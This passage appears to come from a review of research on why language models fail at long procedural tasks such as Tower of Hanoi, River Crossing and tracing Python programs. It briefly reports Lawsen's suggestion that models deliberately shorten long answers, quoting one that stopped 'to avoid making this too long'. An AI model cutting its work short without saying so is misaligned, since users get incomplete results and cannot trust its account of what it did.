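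Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where the tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. These puzzles have no solution, but every failure was counted against the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this and states that, in general, a boat for k people is enough only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, so the limit for a boat that holds three is five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the larger River Crossing puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

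Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit or stopped early. At about 10 tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks. He suggests that models deliberately shorten long answers, and his reply quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

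Output limits explain little of the collapse at seven to nine disks. If they were the cause, the list of moves should be correct up to the point where it stops. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached that limit.

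**Slips in execution.** Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, proposed a different explanation. The models follow the correct plan for many moves, so they must know it, and they fail because they eventually make a mistake in carrying it out. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

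H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row without an error. That rises to 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy.

This fits the Tower of Hanoi results fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to one mistake in about 150 moves. The same error rate would give these accuracies at other sizes:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy at a constant error rate |
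|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the accuracy. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks therefore shows a sudden collapse, although the error rate per move never changes.

Shojaee and colleagues reject random sampling as the cause of the failures, since R1 began failing with one fewer disk when it always chose the most likely token. This rules out unlucky token choices, but the most likely token can still be wrong. A better argument against a constant error rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. At a constant rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move in both puzzles.

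Sinha and colleagues also found that error rates can rise as a task goes on. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without written reasoning. The researchers then edited the earlier totals in the conversation to include more or fewer mistakes, and the models made more mistakes when those totals contained more. Reasoning models did not show this effect and completed far more steps.

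If slips are the main problem, checking each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi, using separate model calls for each step and taking votes until one answer led by a fixed margin. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, the votes are independent, and there is only one wrong alternative. With a required lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without an error. The researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, so the result shows reliable execution but is only weak evidence of planning ability.

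Slips and output limits do not explain the failures on small River Crossing puzzles. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four, even though it was almost perfect on Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples are rarer on the web. The puzzle also requires more search, because a solver has more possible moves and no simple rule for choosing the next one. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise argues that three properties limit what such models can learn: the length of the solution, the number of available moves, and how local the effect of each move is.

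The rest of the dispute is largely about what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include following logical steps, so they think a model that fails with the algorithm in its prompt has a reasoning problem. Sinha and colleagues separate planning from execution, and would expect the same result from a model that knew the algorithm but kept making mistakes in carrying it out. Lawsen reports, from only a few trials, that several models could write a correct program for 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. Similarly, a correct one-line program for parity shows that a model knows the procedure, but not that it could have discovered it or could carry it out by hand.

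### Mistakes in running ordinary programs

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks closer to everyday programming than Tower of Hanoi solutions or long lists of swaps. They asked four reasoning models to work out the output of 427 Python programs from two coding benchmarks, with 12 inputs per program. Five inputs were typical, five were extreme but valid, and two were invalid. Success rates ranged from about 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the benchmark and the type of input.

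The researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and marked where it first departed from the real execution. About half the failures on valid inputs began at a basic statement, such as an assignment or an arithmetic update. Calculation mistakes were the most common of the nine kinds of error and made up nearly half the total. In one case, a model evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8, which made later values in the sequence wrong too. In another, a model counted 96 items in a list of 100. Other models skipped an update inside a loop, or reached the right string but copied it incorrectly into the final answer.

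These failures resemble the ones on variable assignment, where a single wrong update can make every value that depends on it wrong. Even a simple loop can require many updates. The programs that caused failures had fewer branches and loops on average than those the models handled correctly, with a complexity score of 2.8 compared with 4.1, so complicated program structure does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

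Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether supplying correct calculations would repair the answers, and it fixed 58% of the 439 calculation failures. In the remaining cases, the models sometimes failed to use the value they received or made new errors afterwards. The researchers found each mistake themselves, wrote the calculation by hand, and returned its result along with the correct part of the reasoning. A model working alone would first have to notice that it needed help, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model with a calculator would avoid the mistake.

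### Famous proofs and long lists of swaps

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*, a manuscript that presents a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Koplow and colleagues cite it as a sign that language models can reason about unfamiliar problems. But the accuracy of commercial models released that same month fell to chance on StateBench's long swap programs.

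The two results are compatible because mistakes have different consequences in the two tasks. A model searching for a proof can make many mistakes and still produce a correct proof, because it can abandon approaches that fail and a proof checker can test every line of the final argument. In a swap program, the model gets no signal when it makes a mistake, and one wrong update out of thousands can make the final state wrong. An open problem may also require new mathematical ideas, whereas every step of a swap program is routine.

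A model with poor accuracy on long swap programs may therefore still be able to reason about harder problems. Perfect accuracy does not show that a model reasons well either, since a few lines of Python can solve both parity and variable assignment but do nothing else.

### Uses in AI safety research

Li and colleagues write that identifying the mechanisms inside language models can help researchers make models more robust, control their behavior and predict their failures, especially when those mechanisms differ from algorithms people would design. Parity and rearrangements are good tasks for testing methods of identifying these mechanisms, because researchers can work out in advance what a probe or a patching experiment should find.

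A known target also helps catch faulty evaluations. A simple search program could have shown that six pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three, before anyone marked the models wrong for failing to solve the puzzle.

Good results on familiar inputs are also not enough to show which procedure a network has learned. Tests at familiar lengths alone would not have distinguished Li and colleagues' two kinds of network, although one kind usually stayed accurate on longer sequences.

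The difference in that case was between two ways of computing the same answer. Parity and variable assignment do not require a model to choose between aims, so the results provide no direct evidence about a model's goals or whether it would conceal them.
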